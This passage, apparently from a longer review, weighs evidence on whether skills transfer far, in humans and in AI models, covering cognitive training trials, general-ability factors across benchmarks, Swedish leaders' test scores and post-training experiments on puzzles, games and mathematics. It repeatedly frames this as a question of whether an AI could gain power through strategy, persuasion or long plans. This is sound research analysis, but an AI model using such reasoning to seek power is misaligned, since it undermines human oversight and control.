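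| The fortress story | About 30% |
| The story and a hint that it might help | About 75% |

The hint contained no information about rays or tumours, so nearly half of the students must have remembered the story and been able to adapt it, but not thought of it until they were prompted. The main difficulty was retrieving the knowledge. A test without a hint would have made these students look as if they had learned nothing useful.

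Fong and colleagues found something similar when they asked why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal is usually disappointed. Only 5% of students who had never taken statistics suggested that the first meal was partly luck. In another version of the question, the traveller can't read the menu and chooses by dropping a pencil on it, and 50% mentioned chance. But few of these students explained the point well in either version, so a cue can remind people of a rule without improving their understanding of it. Most scientists with doctorates gave good explanations, and 80% of them mentioned chance even without the pencil.

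Hints are less help outside the laboratory. The students had just read the story, and the experimenter's hint directed them to it. A person with a real problem has a lifetime of memories to search and no experimenter to point out the right one. Gick and Holyoak also found that students who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it without a hint, probably because the comparison helped them see the general principle.

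### Learning the next thing faster

In 1999 the education researchers John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that most research on transfer does not measure how quickly people improve at a new task, a gap that Thorndike and Woodworth had admitted in their own research. Experimenters usually give people a new problem and don't let them consult anyone or anything, whereas in ordinary life people can ask questions, look things up and try again. Bransford and Schwartz proposed testing "preparation for future learning", meaning how well earlier experience helps people learn when they get the chance.

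In one example, ten-year-olds and university students both wrote poor plans to protect bald eagles, so on the usual kind of test the extra years of education seemed to have made little difference. When the two groups then listed questions they would want to ask, the children wanted to know what eagles eat and how big they are, while the students asked about habitats and predators. The students seemed better prepared to learn what they needed. However, they were also older, so education may not explain the difference, and their questions don't show that they would have learned faster.

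An experiment by the same two researchers gives more direct evidence. Some students looked for patterns in data from psychology experiments on memory, while others summarised a text about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had worked with the data were later much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. Working with the data helped little without the lecture, so it seems to have mainly prepared students to learn from the lecture, and a test given beforehand would have missed this benefit. The lecture and the test were both about memory research, though, so this was near transfer. The experiment shows how the usual tests can miss a benefit, but not that such benefits extend to distant subjects.

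If they do, far transfer may be more common than the trials suggest. This kind of transfer would also matter most to someone who wanted power and had time to learn.

### Older adults ten years later

Long follow-ups can also pick up effects that an immediate test misses. ACTIVE is the largest trial of cognitive training in healthy older people. Its 2,802 participants were between 65 and 94 when they joined (Willis and Rebok, 2019, *OVERVIEW OF THE ACTIVE STUDY AT 20 YEARS*). The trial randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to no training. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors* says the training took ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, and that some people had extra sessions about one and three years later. Speed training meant finding things on a screen in less and less time.

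The gains were mostly in the skills people had practised. According to the review *Alzheimer's disease prevention*, the groups trained in reasoning and in speed still did better at those skills after ten years, and all three trained groups had declined less in daily activities. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports that the rate of dementia over ten years was 29% lower after speed training, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% lower to 0.2% lower.

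That interval barely excludes the possibility of no effect. If none of the three kinds of training worked and each comparison with the control group had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14%. The control group also had no activity to match the training, so people in the training groups may have benefited from the company or the encouragement to stay active.

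Even a real reduction in dementia would be weak evidence of a transferred skill. The training might protect the brain without teaching people anything they could use on another task. Or it might make people feel sharper, so that they go out more and look after themselves better. To show transfer, the trial would have to find that trained people did better at an unpractised task because of what they had learned. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) acknowledge that such training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday functioning in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING*, their introduction to later work on ACTIVE.

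### How much of step 1 survives

Step 1 of the transfer argument, that human training rarely transfers far, holds for a few weeks' practice at one exercise, but not for all human learning. Far transfer occurs when learning is long and varied, as at school, or when people learn an explicit rule that fits many situations. It is more likely when something reminds them to use what they know.

The gains are mostly modest, however. A year of school adds perhaps two IQ points, and an hour of probability training makes forecasts slightly better. After 12 years of school, nobody can practise law or command an army without much more training. So a sceptic can still argue that transfer in humans is usually too small to replace practice at the task itself.

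That weaker version of step 1 gives less support to step 3, the claim that an AI system's skill will stay close to its training. Pretraining is long and varied, as school is, and it includes many explanations of general rules. The human evidence gives us reason to expect some transfer from training of that kind, but we can't use it to estimate how much, because no person has had an education on the scale of pretraining.

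## General ability in people and AI models, and its link to power

People who do well on memory tests tend to do well on reasoning tests too. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this kind of correlation in 1904, and later researchers have found it in many sets of mental tests and many populations. Yet practising memory exercises rarely improves reasoning. These findings seem to conflict, because if abilities go together so reliably, improving one ought to improve the others.

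The paradox disappears once we separate differences between people from changes within one person. Suppose every test score is the sum of a general part, which is the same across all of a person's tests, and a part specific to that test. If the two parts vary equally from person to person, scores on any two tests will correlate at 0.5. Now suppose practice raises only the specific part. Someone who practises repeating digits could get much better at it without improving at logic puzzles, but people who are naturally good at repeating digits would still tend to be good at puzzles. This fits Sala and colleagues' explanation that people who excel in several fields do so because they have higher general ability.

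So weak transfer in people shows that practising one task is a poor way to raise the general part of ability, not that human ability is narrow. Nobody has found a method that raises the general part much in adults. AI developers, however, can build a larger network or train a new one on more data. If AI models also have a general part, and developers can raise it, then AI models could improve at distant tasks without transfer from any one task to another. Whether this is likely depends on what the general part is.

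### Three explanations of *g*

Psychologists disagree about what lies behind *g*, the general factor in people's test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the fact that scores on different tests correlate, from "psychological *g*", a single mental capacity that causes the correlation. Psychological *g* is much more controversial than psychometric *g*, which is well established. When researchers build separate sets of tests, the *g* scores from one set correlate with those from another at more than 0.95.

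Spearman thought that *g* had one cause, which he called "mental energy". Later candidates include the speed of the brain and the efficiency of a particular brain network. If *g* does have a single cause of this kind, memory exercises fail to improve reasoning because they don't make the brain faster or more efficient. An AI model's general ability might have a comparable cause, such as the size of its network. Improving it would improve performance at every task that depends on it, including tasks that developers never trained the model to do.

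In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores could correlate without any single cause. If the mind has 1,000 small processes and each test uses a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250. If all the processes matter equally, their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Thomson's model resembles the common-elements theory of transfer. If memory and reasoning tests share so many processes, practice that improved those processes should help with both. The failure of the training trials suggests that practice mostly teaches methods for one kind of task and leaves the shared processes unchanged. On this account, an AI model's ability would extend to strategy only as far as strategy used the same processes as the tasks the model already did well.

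A third explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities begin separately and then help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes it easier to follow an argument. Over many years, these small benefits make abilities rise together. On this account, transfer is real but slow, so a trial of a few weeks would miss it. This explanation is the least favourable to the transfer argument, because pretraining improves a very large number of skills together over very long training.

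All three explanations fit both the correlations and the failure of short training, so we can't use this evidence to choose among them. But under any of the three, human ability could be quite general even though a few weeks of exercises improve only one skill. This weakens step 3 of the transfer argument, the claim that an AI system's skill will stay close to its training. The human trials alone can't support that claim, so we need evidence about machines.

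### How to compute a general factor

To measure how strongly scores on a set of tests correlate, researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Variance measures how much the scores differ from one another. With *K* tests, the total variance is *K*. Researchers then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. This sum is the first factor, or more strictly the first principal component.

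If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the best choice is to weight all the tests equally, and the first factor explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K*

The formula follows from adding up the scores. The sum of *K* scores has a variance of *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*, because each test contributes its own variance of 1 plus *r* for every other test. Dividing this variance by *K* rescales the weights so that their squares sum to 1, and gives 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. Dividing by *K* again gives the share of the total variance.

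If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.90, their first factor explains (1 + 3 × 0.90) ÷ 4, or 92.5%, of the variance. If they correlate at 0.5, it explains 62.5%. If they don't correlate at all, it still explains 25%, because each test contains a quarter of the variance. In people, the first factor typically explains 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer.

A large first factor means that those in a group who do better on one test also do better on the others. This could be true of a group even if everyone in it is bad at all of them. The factor also describes a group and not an individual, so we can't ask how much of a single AI model's ability is general in this sense.

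### General factors in AI models

Krakauer applied this method to 39 AI models released between February 2019 and December 2025, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. The tests were benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. The main analysis used four, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and writing short programs. Only 22 models had scores on all four.

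| Period | Models | Average correlation between tests | Variance explained by first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The formula reproduces the first three percentages almost exactly. For the last period it gives only 57%, because the correlations in that group were far from equal.

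Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to how companies built their models. In 2023 and early 2024 they all used much the same method, training larger networks on more text, and their models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialise, and some released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were especially strong at hard mathematics and science, so a model's score on one test became a less reliable guide to its scores on others.

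The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. If we gave four unrelated tests to four models, the first factor would explain about 60% of the variance on average, since with so few models some of the scores always line up by chance. Krakauer accepts that the figure is only descriptive. The decline could also have happened because most models were getting nearly full marks on the tests. The small differences that remain are then partly noise, and noise on one test doesn't correlate with noise on another, so the general factor would shrink even if companies were not specialising.

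The earlier figures are more reliable. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real connection between the tests. For the eight models of 2023 and early 2024, the first factor of the shuffled scores exceeded about 61% only one time in 20, so 92% is well beyond what chance would produce. The 80% for the next period also passed this check, but the check does not show that the drop from 92% to 80% was real, and that comparison involves only 15 models.

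Krakauer also removed the general factor from a set of five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models gain in one area at the expense of another. However, removing a general factor creates negative correlations automatically. If we subtract a pupil's average mark from each of five marks, the remainders add up to zero, so low ones must balance any high ones. With five subjects, the remainders will correlate at about −0.25 on average, even if no skill interferes with any other. This result is therefore not good evidence for the interference between tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues describe.

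Studies with more models also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Its method leaves out variance unique to a single test, so Krakauer's method would have given a slightly higher figure. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a share of 66%. On these tests, AI models have a stronger general factor than people do.

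The factor is also useful for prediction. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to more than 100,000 questions. They then chose 16 questions for each model that their system had not seen before, picking each question based on the previous answers. They used these answers to predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. But they already had dozens of other models' results on those tasks, so the method can't predict performance on a task that no model has tried. They also left reasoning models out of their main analysis.

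### What the factor may be measuring

In a sample of AI models that covers several years, release dates could make any two tests correlate, because later models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with spelling ability in children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer at school. To allow for release dates, Krakauer used them to estimate each model's expected score on each benchmark, and found that models that beat expectations on one test also beat them on others. For the five benchmarks, the first factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates account for only a small part of the correlation.

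A model's size (its number of weights) matters more. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 publicly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. Similar tasks correlated strongly. Two tasks that both involved remembering the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, whereas judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns accounted for model size, which by the formula lowers the first factor's share of the variance from about 66% to about 51%. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is largely a stand-in for size. But size explained only about half of the variation in the general factor, and the tasks still correlated moderately after accounting for it.

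Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used results from the same public leaderboard as Kearns, so their study is not an independent check on Kearns's findings. They too found a strong general factor that rises steadily with model size. Beneath it they found factors specific to each benchmark, some of which depended much more on post-training. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions were much better at that skill but scored slightly lower on the general factor than other models of the same size. This looks rather like the human trials, in which practice improves the practised skill and little else. But they compared different models rather than running an experiment, and much of the post-training in their data was light compared with what leading companies do now.

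Kearns concludes that what looks like general intelligence in AI models is a stand-in for size, but this makes little difference to the question of power. If larger models are better at almost everything, developers can improve almost everything at once by building larger ones, whereas nobody can double the size of a human brain.

None of these studies shows that skills transfer from one task to another. A company with more money can buy more data for both mathematics and programming, and its models will then do well at both. Companies also consider the benchmarks their customers look at when they train their models, and most use much the same text from the internet. A general factor could therefore come from far transfer, a greater ability to learn, or broad training.

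The tests are also a poor sample of the skills that bring power. Most require a fact, a number, a short program or the answer to a puzzle, and a computer can check most of the answers. Hardly any involve an opponent who adapts, or a plan that takes months to carry out. A general factor summarises only the tests that go into it. If skill in persuasion and strategy correlates with skill in mathematics and programming, a model's score on these benchmarks is also a guide to its ability to gain power, but the factor studies don't show whether these skills correlate.

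Even an ordinary puzzle test can be closely related to general ability in people but only weakly related to it in AI models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. In people, this is one of the tests most closely related to *g*. When the models saw the grids as pictures, their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. People got about 81% of the picture puzzles right but only about 44% of a version written in letters and symbols, while the models generally did better with text. These samples were small, with only nine people attempting each form of the text version.

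### Can we rank minds on one line?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the assumption, common in writing about AI, that intelligence is a single scale with narrow programs near the bottom, people further up and superintelligence at the top. On its account, a mind's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goal it can reach by using information, and the more kinds of environment it can do this in. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. Any single score would depend on the weights chosen, and other weights that seem equally reasonable could rank the same minds differently.

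Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make. They think IQ tests may indicate wider abilities "in one species" but not necessarily in machines. A model with a high IQ score might be bad at many things that people with high scores do well. Similarly, a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a model lacks general ability, just as we don't conclude that people are stupid because they fall for optical illusions.

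They are less convincing about humans. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, they write that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, which is hard to reconcile with a first factor that explains 40 to 60% of the variance. Their case is much stronger for comparisons between species, or between people and machines. The correlations among human abilities may come from how human brains develop, and a machine that learns differently need not have them.

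This objection matters less if we ask about power instead of intelligence. We then need to know whether a system could win a particular contest, not whether it is more intelligent than people overall, and the contest determines which skills count. A system that negotiated brilliantly and could break into computers might be dangerous even if it was very bad at recognising objects in a cluttered kitchen. But uneven abilities could also be a weakness, because an opponent could discover what the system was bad at and exploit it.

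### Test scores of Swedish leaders

If general ability brings power, powerful people should have high ability. Sweden has unusually good data on this. For decades it required young men to take a two-day assessment for military service at 18 or 19, which included an intelligence test and, for many of them, a psychologist's rating of their leadership potential. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who stood for local or national office.

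The intelligence test has a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Barak and Edelman reproduce the averages for several occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
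| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

On an IQ scale, these averages correspond to about 110 for members of parliament, 113 for heads of large firms and 118 for doctors.

Barak and Edelman think these figures support their view that extra ability is of limited use in long-term strategy. Running a country or a company requires looking further ahead than treating a patient does, but leaders score lower than doctors. The gap is hard to explain by leadership being unattractive work, since the heads of large firms earned about three times as much as doctors. They argue that if the skills these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They accept that intelligence is more than IQ, but they expect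 AI's main advantage over people to be in processing large amounts of information quickly, and they treat IQ as a rough measure of that skill in humans.

The same data also contain evidence that people with more power tend to have higher ability. Heads of larger firms score higher than heads of smaller ones. In politics, Dal Bó and colleagues found that ability rises at each stage, from people who stand for the local council and lose, to those who win, to mayors, and then to members of parliament. Family background doesn't fully explain this, since politicians scored higher than their own brothers, and their parents' incomes and occupations were close to those of the whole population. The one exception is that mayors score slightly lower than members of parliament, although Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member.

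Comparing leaders with doctors is less informative, because the figures show who enters each occupation rather than what makes people succeed in it. Medical schools select applicants largely by grades and test results, so doctors would have high scores even if the work did not require them. Voters and company boards also consider other qualities, and many people who could run a large company would rather be doctors. To test whether ability helps leaders, we would need to compare more and less able people in the same position.

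In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) combined the intelligence test with height and a measure of noncognitive ability (roughly, personality and social skill). The typical head of a large Swedish company was in the top 5% of men on this combination. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in noncognitive ability. Higher scores went with higher pay in a nearly straight line, with no sign of levelling off near the top, but the correlations were fairly weak. An earlier working paper version of the study (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2014) reports that heads of large companies were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that these traits accounted for less than a quarter of the difference between their pay and everyone else's.

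Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. If Sweden has roughly 100,000 men in the top 5% and only a few thousand large companies and senior political posts, most of these men will never have much power. Luck, ambition, contacts and experience must also matter a good deal. High intelligence therefore doesn't automatically lead to power, though it may still help those who seek it.

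### Ability and performance at work

Studies of ordinary jobs come closer to the comparison we need, because they measure how well people of different ability do the same work. For many years, psychologists' standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered that estimate to 0.31.

Most of the reduction comes from a change in how researchers apply one statistical correction. Employers tend to hire applicants with high scores, so the people they hire differ less in ability than the applicants did, which makes ability look less important than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had applied a large adjustment to many studies that needed only a small one or none. A later analysis by Sackett and other colleagues, which used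 only studies from this century, put the correlation at 0.22.

At a correlation of 0.31, ability accounts for about 10% of the differences in performance. Of two workers picked at random, the one with more ability would be the better performer about 60% of the time, compared with 67% at a correlation of 0.51. These figures rely mostly on supervisors' ratings, which are imperfect, and they measure job performance, not how much power people gain.

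They also let us check Barak and Edelman's claim about the top 0.1%. If success as a leader correlates with ability at 0.31, and the most successful 1 in 1,000 people always lead, those leaders would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in success but only about 1.0 (0.31 × 3.4) above average in ability. The heads of large Swedish firms are 0.85 above average. For leaders to average three standard deviations above everyone else in ability, the correlation would have to be about 0.9, and almost nothing else would matter. So the Swedish scores are roughly what we would expect if ability helps leaders about as much as it helps other workers. They are evidence against the idea that ability is nearly all that matters, but they don't show that it matters less at long range.

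Even a weak relationship could have large effects if a machine were far enough outside the human range. With a correlation of 0.31, a person two standard deviations above average in ability would be expected to perform about 0.6 standard deviations above average. If the relationship stayed linear, a system ten standard deviations above the human average in ability would perform 3.1 standard deviations above it, better than 999 people in 1,000. But nobody has observed a mind at that level, and there is no good reason to assume the relationship stays linear so far beyond the data. The line might flatten, as Barak and Edelman's argument about unpredictability suggests, or become steeper if a more capable system could make plans that no human could. The difference between humans and chimpanzees shows that a gap in ability between species can matter far more than the gaps within one.

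Suppose a delivery company's couriers all travel on foot. Running speed might have little to do with who delivers the most parcels, because knowing the streets and getting on with customers matter more. A van could still make a big difference. But if couriers spent most of their day waiting for people to answer the door, a van that went ten times as fast would not let them deliver ten times as many parcels.

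## Whether training on one task improves AI models on distant ones

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the student who practised less to have the better career. Sutskever thinks AI models are like the student who practised more, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train the models on them all. That could explain why a model does well on hard tests but struggles with ordinary programming. For example, it may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then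 bring back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever's comparison of two students separates skill from the ability to learn, as Chollet does. It doesn't show that heavy practice keeps a skill from transferring to other tasks, because the student who needed only 100 hours may have been more talented and would then have had the better career anyway. Sutskever also suggests a simpler explanation, that models do better on tests than in practical use because developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests.

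Researchers can check part of his claim with experiments much like human training trials. They test a pretrained model, post-train it on one kind of task, and test it again on others. These experiments compare the same model before and after post-training, whereas studies of the general factor in benchmark scores compare models that differ in many ways. Most of the experiments use Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because its weights are public. The models' names include their size, so Qwen2.5-3B has about 3 billion weights. The gains below are in percentage points.

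### Training on puzzles and games

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of over 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on one category of puzzle at a time, then tested it on other categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

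| Tested on | Before training | Trained on games | Trained on algorithms | Trained on algebra | Trained on logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 | 52.9 | – | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | – | 45.2 | 46.1 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 6.8 | 23.2 | – | – |
| Cognition (shapes and patterns, written as text) | 11.6 | 24.7 | – | – | 24.9 |
| Graphs (networks of linked points) | 19.8 | 22.5 | – | – | 28.9 |
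| Algorithms | 13.5 | – | – | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| Games | 8.4 | – | – | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.3 | – | 4.2 | – |

Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points and the cognition score by 13.1. No memory exercise for people has had effects like these on distant tasks. But scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles fell slightly.

The model hardly learned to play the games. Its rewards soon stopped rising, and in a related experiment, training on some games raised accuracy on an unfamiliar one only from 0% to 3.3%. So the improvement in algebra probably didn't come from skill at games. The model may instead have picked up habits that help with any puzzle, such as working in steps and giving the answer in the required form. The training gave a small bonus for correct form, which may have raised the algebra score because a marking program can miss a correct answer given in the wrong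 form.

Training on very simple games can also improve a model's mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a basic negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did, and its reward depended only on the result of the game. Although the training contained no mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across six mathematics tests and two tests covering science and other academic subjects. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%.

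Liu and colleagues think the games teach ways of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and the opponent bets. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. If the opponent is equally likely to hold either card, calling breaks even on average, while folding always loses one chip. Many mathematics problems also require listing the cases and weighting each by its probability. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called this an element the two tasks share.

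The size of the effect varies a lot, however. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2.0 points from the same games. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B using the published code, and the average score on the same eight tests rose only about 4 points, from 33.1% to 37.5%.

Feng and colleagues then changed the reward to favour reasoning that might be useful elsewhere. GPT-4 read a sample of the games and scored how abstract the reasoning was, from 0 to 1, and how well it developed from turn to turn, from −1 to 1. The training signal for a game was:

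(result − expected result) × abstraction score + 0.2 × development score

A win therefore counted in full if the model reached it by listing cases and computing averages, but for little if it relied on a rule of thumb about kings. The average on the eight tests rose to 43.3%, but some of this improvement may have come from GPT-4's judgement of good reasoning rather than the games. Some of the tests are also tiny. On one mathematics competition with 30 questions, a rise from 10% to 20% means only three more correct answers. The programming result is more reliable because the test has 164 tasks, and both methods raised the score from 68% to about 77 or 78%.

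### Training on mathematics alone

Developers rely heavily on mathematics in post-training because the answers are easy to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other was imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model. (Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.)

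| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
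| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two methods had similar effects on mathematics, but reinforcement learning raised scores on all eight of the other tests, while imitation lowered them on six. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found the same contrast across model sizes and families.

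Some of the largest gains may not reflect better reasoning. Before training, the model scored only about 10% on planning and on questions about a conversation, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the expected format. Planning also improved just as much after imitation training, which damaged most other skills. Reinforcement learning did transfer to the other six tests, raising scores by about 7 points on average, compared with 26 points across four mathematics tests.

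One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning rewards answers the model produced itself, while imitation trains it to copy another model's words. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word-by-word predictions much less than imitation did. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (December 2025), Bai, Sun and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that one method changes the model's weights more than the other. Both methods changed about 98% of the weights, and by similar amounts.

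Bai and colleagues also tested separate skills such as calculating, listing every possibility, simulating a process and spotting errors. Imitation made a 4-billion-weight model about three times as good at spotting errors in mathematics but worse at listing and simulating. Reinforcement learning improved skills more evenly, but both methods transferred only weakly to tasks that need little reasoning. The study used 14-billion-weight models that Huan and colleagues had trained, so it isn't an independent check on their results.

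How far training transfers also depends on the subject of the test. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one of six areas at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other areas, but they hardly improved at logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) or questions about tables unless they practised those directly. Even in mathematics and programming, training in other areas helped much less on the hardest tests than on the easier ones.

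Zebra puzzles, in which clues about a row of houses determine who lives in each, are an extreme case. Two public models with 7 billion weights each, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1% or less on them. Cheng and colleagues trained a model of the same size on all six areas, including these puzzles, and it scored 39%, although it did worse than the other two on a standard mathematics test.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found even less transfer. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models generally improved on mathematics tests they had not trained for, but their scores on 164 programming tasks and 200 science questions barely changed. The larger models got worse at Zebra logic puzzles, especially those with 14 billion weights.

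These results are hard to reconcile with the cross-domain study, because Tan and colleagues used the same family of models and took their problems from the same collection. The timing of the tests may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues tested their models every ten training steps and kept the version with the best average, so they would have missed any later decline. The difficulty of the problems may also matter. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly hard mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on a difficult competition, compared with 15.8% for a model trained on a mix of easy and hard ones. But it scored only 73.1% on a simple programming test, compared with 82.3% for the model trained on the mix, and much of that drop came after about 100 steps. Tan and colleagues used a set of problems that Cheng's group had filtered for difficulty. Long practice at hard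 mathematics may therefore undo some of the early gains in other subjects, which would fit Sutskever's story about the student who practised too much.

### Drawing out what pretraining supplied

The leading explanation for these mixed results is that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues review some of the best evidence for this, experiments in which Qwen models became better at mathematics even when researchers rewarded them at random or for wrong answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have made the models use their existing abilities more often.

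Researchers can also compare trained and untrained models by giving both many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Giving a model many attempts therefore shows which problems it can solve occasionally. When Cheng and colleagues gave models many attempts at problems from a mathematics competition, the untrained 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. Training had made the model more reliable but apparently hadn't enabled it to solve more of the problems.

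On this account, transfer should be widest in subjects where pretraining was richest. The internet contains a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so training in almost any area might be enough to draw out those skills. Zebra puzzles are rarer, so a model has less to draw on and needs direct practice. The account also explains how a model could improve at algebra after training on games it never learned to play. It may explain why results differ between model families too. Useless rewards help Qwen much more than most other models, and Qwen also gained much more than Llama from simple games. Similarly, in the fortress and tumour experiment, a hint prompted people to use what they already knew.

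But post-training can probably teach new skills too. Cheng and colleagues found that the trained models solved Zebra puzzles that the untrained ones did not solve even with many attempts. On the mathematics competition, the untrained 32-billion-weight model never matched the trained one. The link to pretraining is also partly a guess, since they did not measure how much text on each subject the models had seen. And plenty of text on a subject can't be enough by itself, because programming is common in pretraining but barely improved in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

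### What this implies for strategic skills

People have written a great deal about negotiation, politics, advertising and war. If post-training draws out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, training on mathematics and programming may also improve its performance on some strategic tasks, such as working out what a rival company wants or listing an opponent's options. But most of this writing describes strategy after the event, and people who plan frauds or coups tend not to publish their methods. A general's memoirs explain the decisions that mattered, but don't give the reader practice at making such decisions against an enemy who responds. Models may need direct practice at skills that depend on this kind of experience, as they did with Zebra puzzles.

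None of these experiments tested that prediction, because none measured whether training on mathematics makes a model more persuasive or better at carrying out a long plan against opponents. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who used games that neither model had practised to compare their own model with one trained by the SPIRAL method. In the bluffing game Truth and Deception, their model won 80% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the SPIRAL model won 72%. Each model played only ten matches, so the difference is less than one win, and Feng and colleagues did not report a result for an untrained model.

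If post-training only drew out existing abilities, training on mathematics could not by itself make a model better at strategy than pretraining had made possible. To get past that limit, developers would need richer pretraining or direct practice at strategy.

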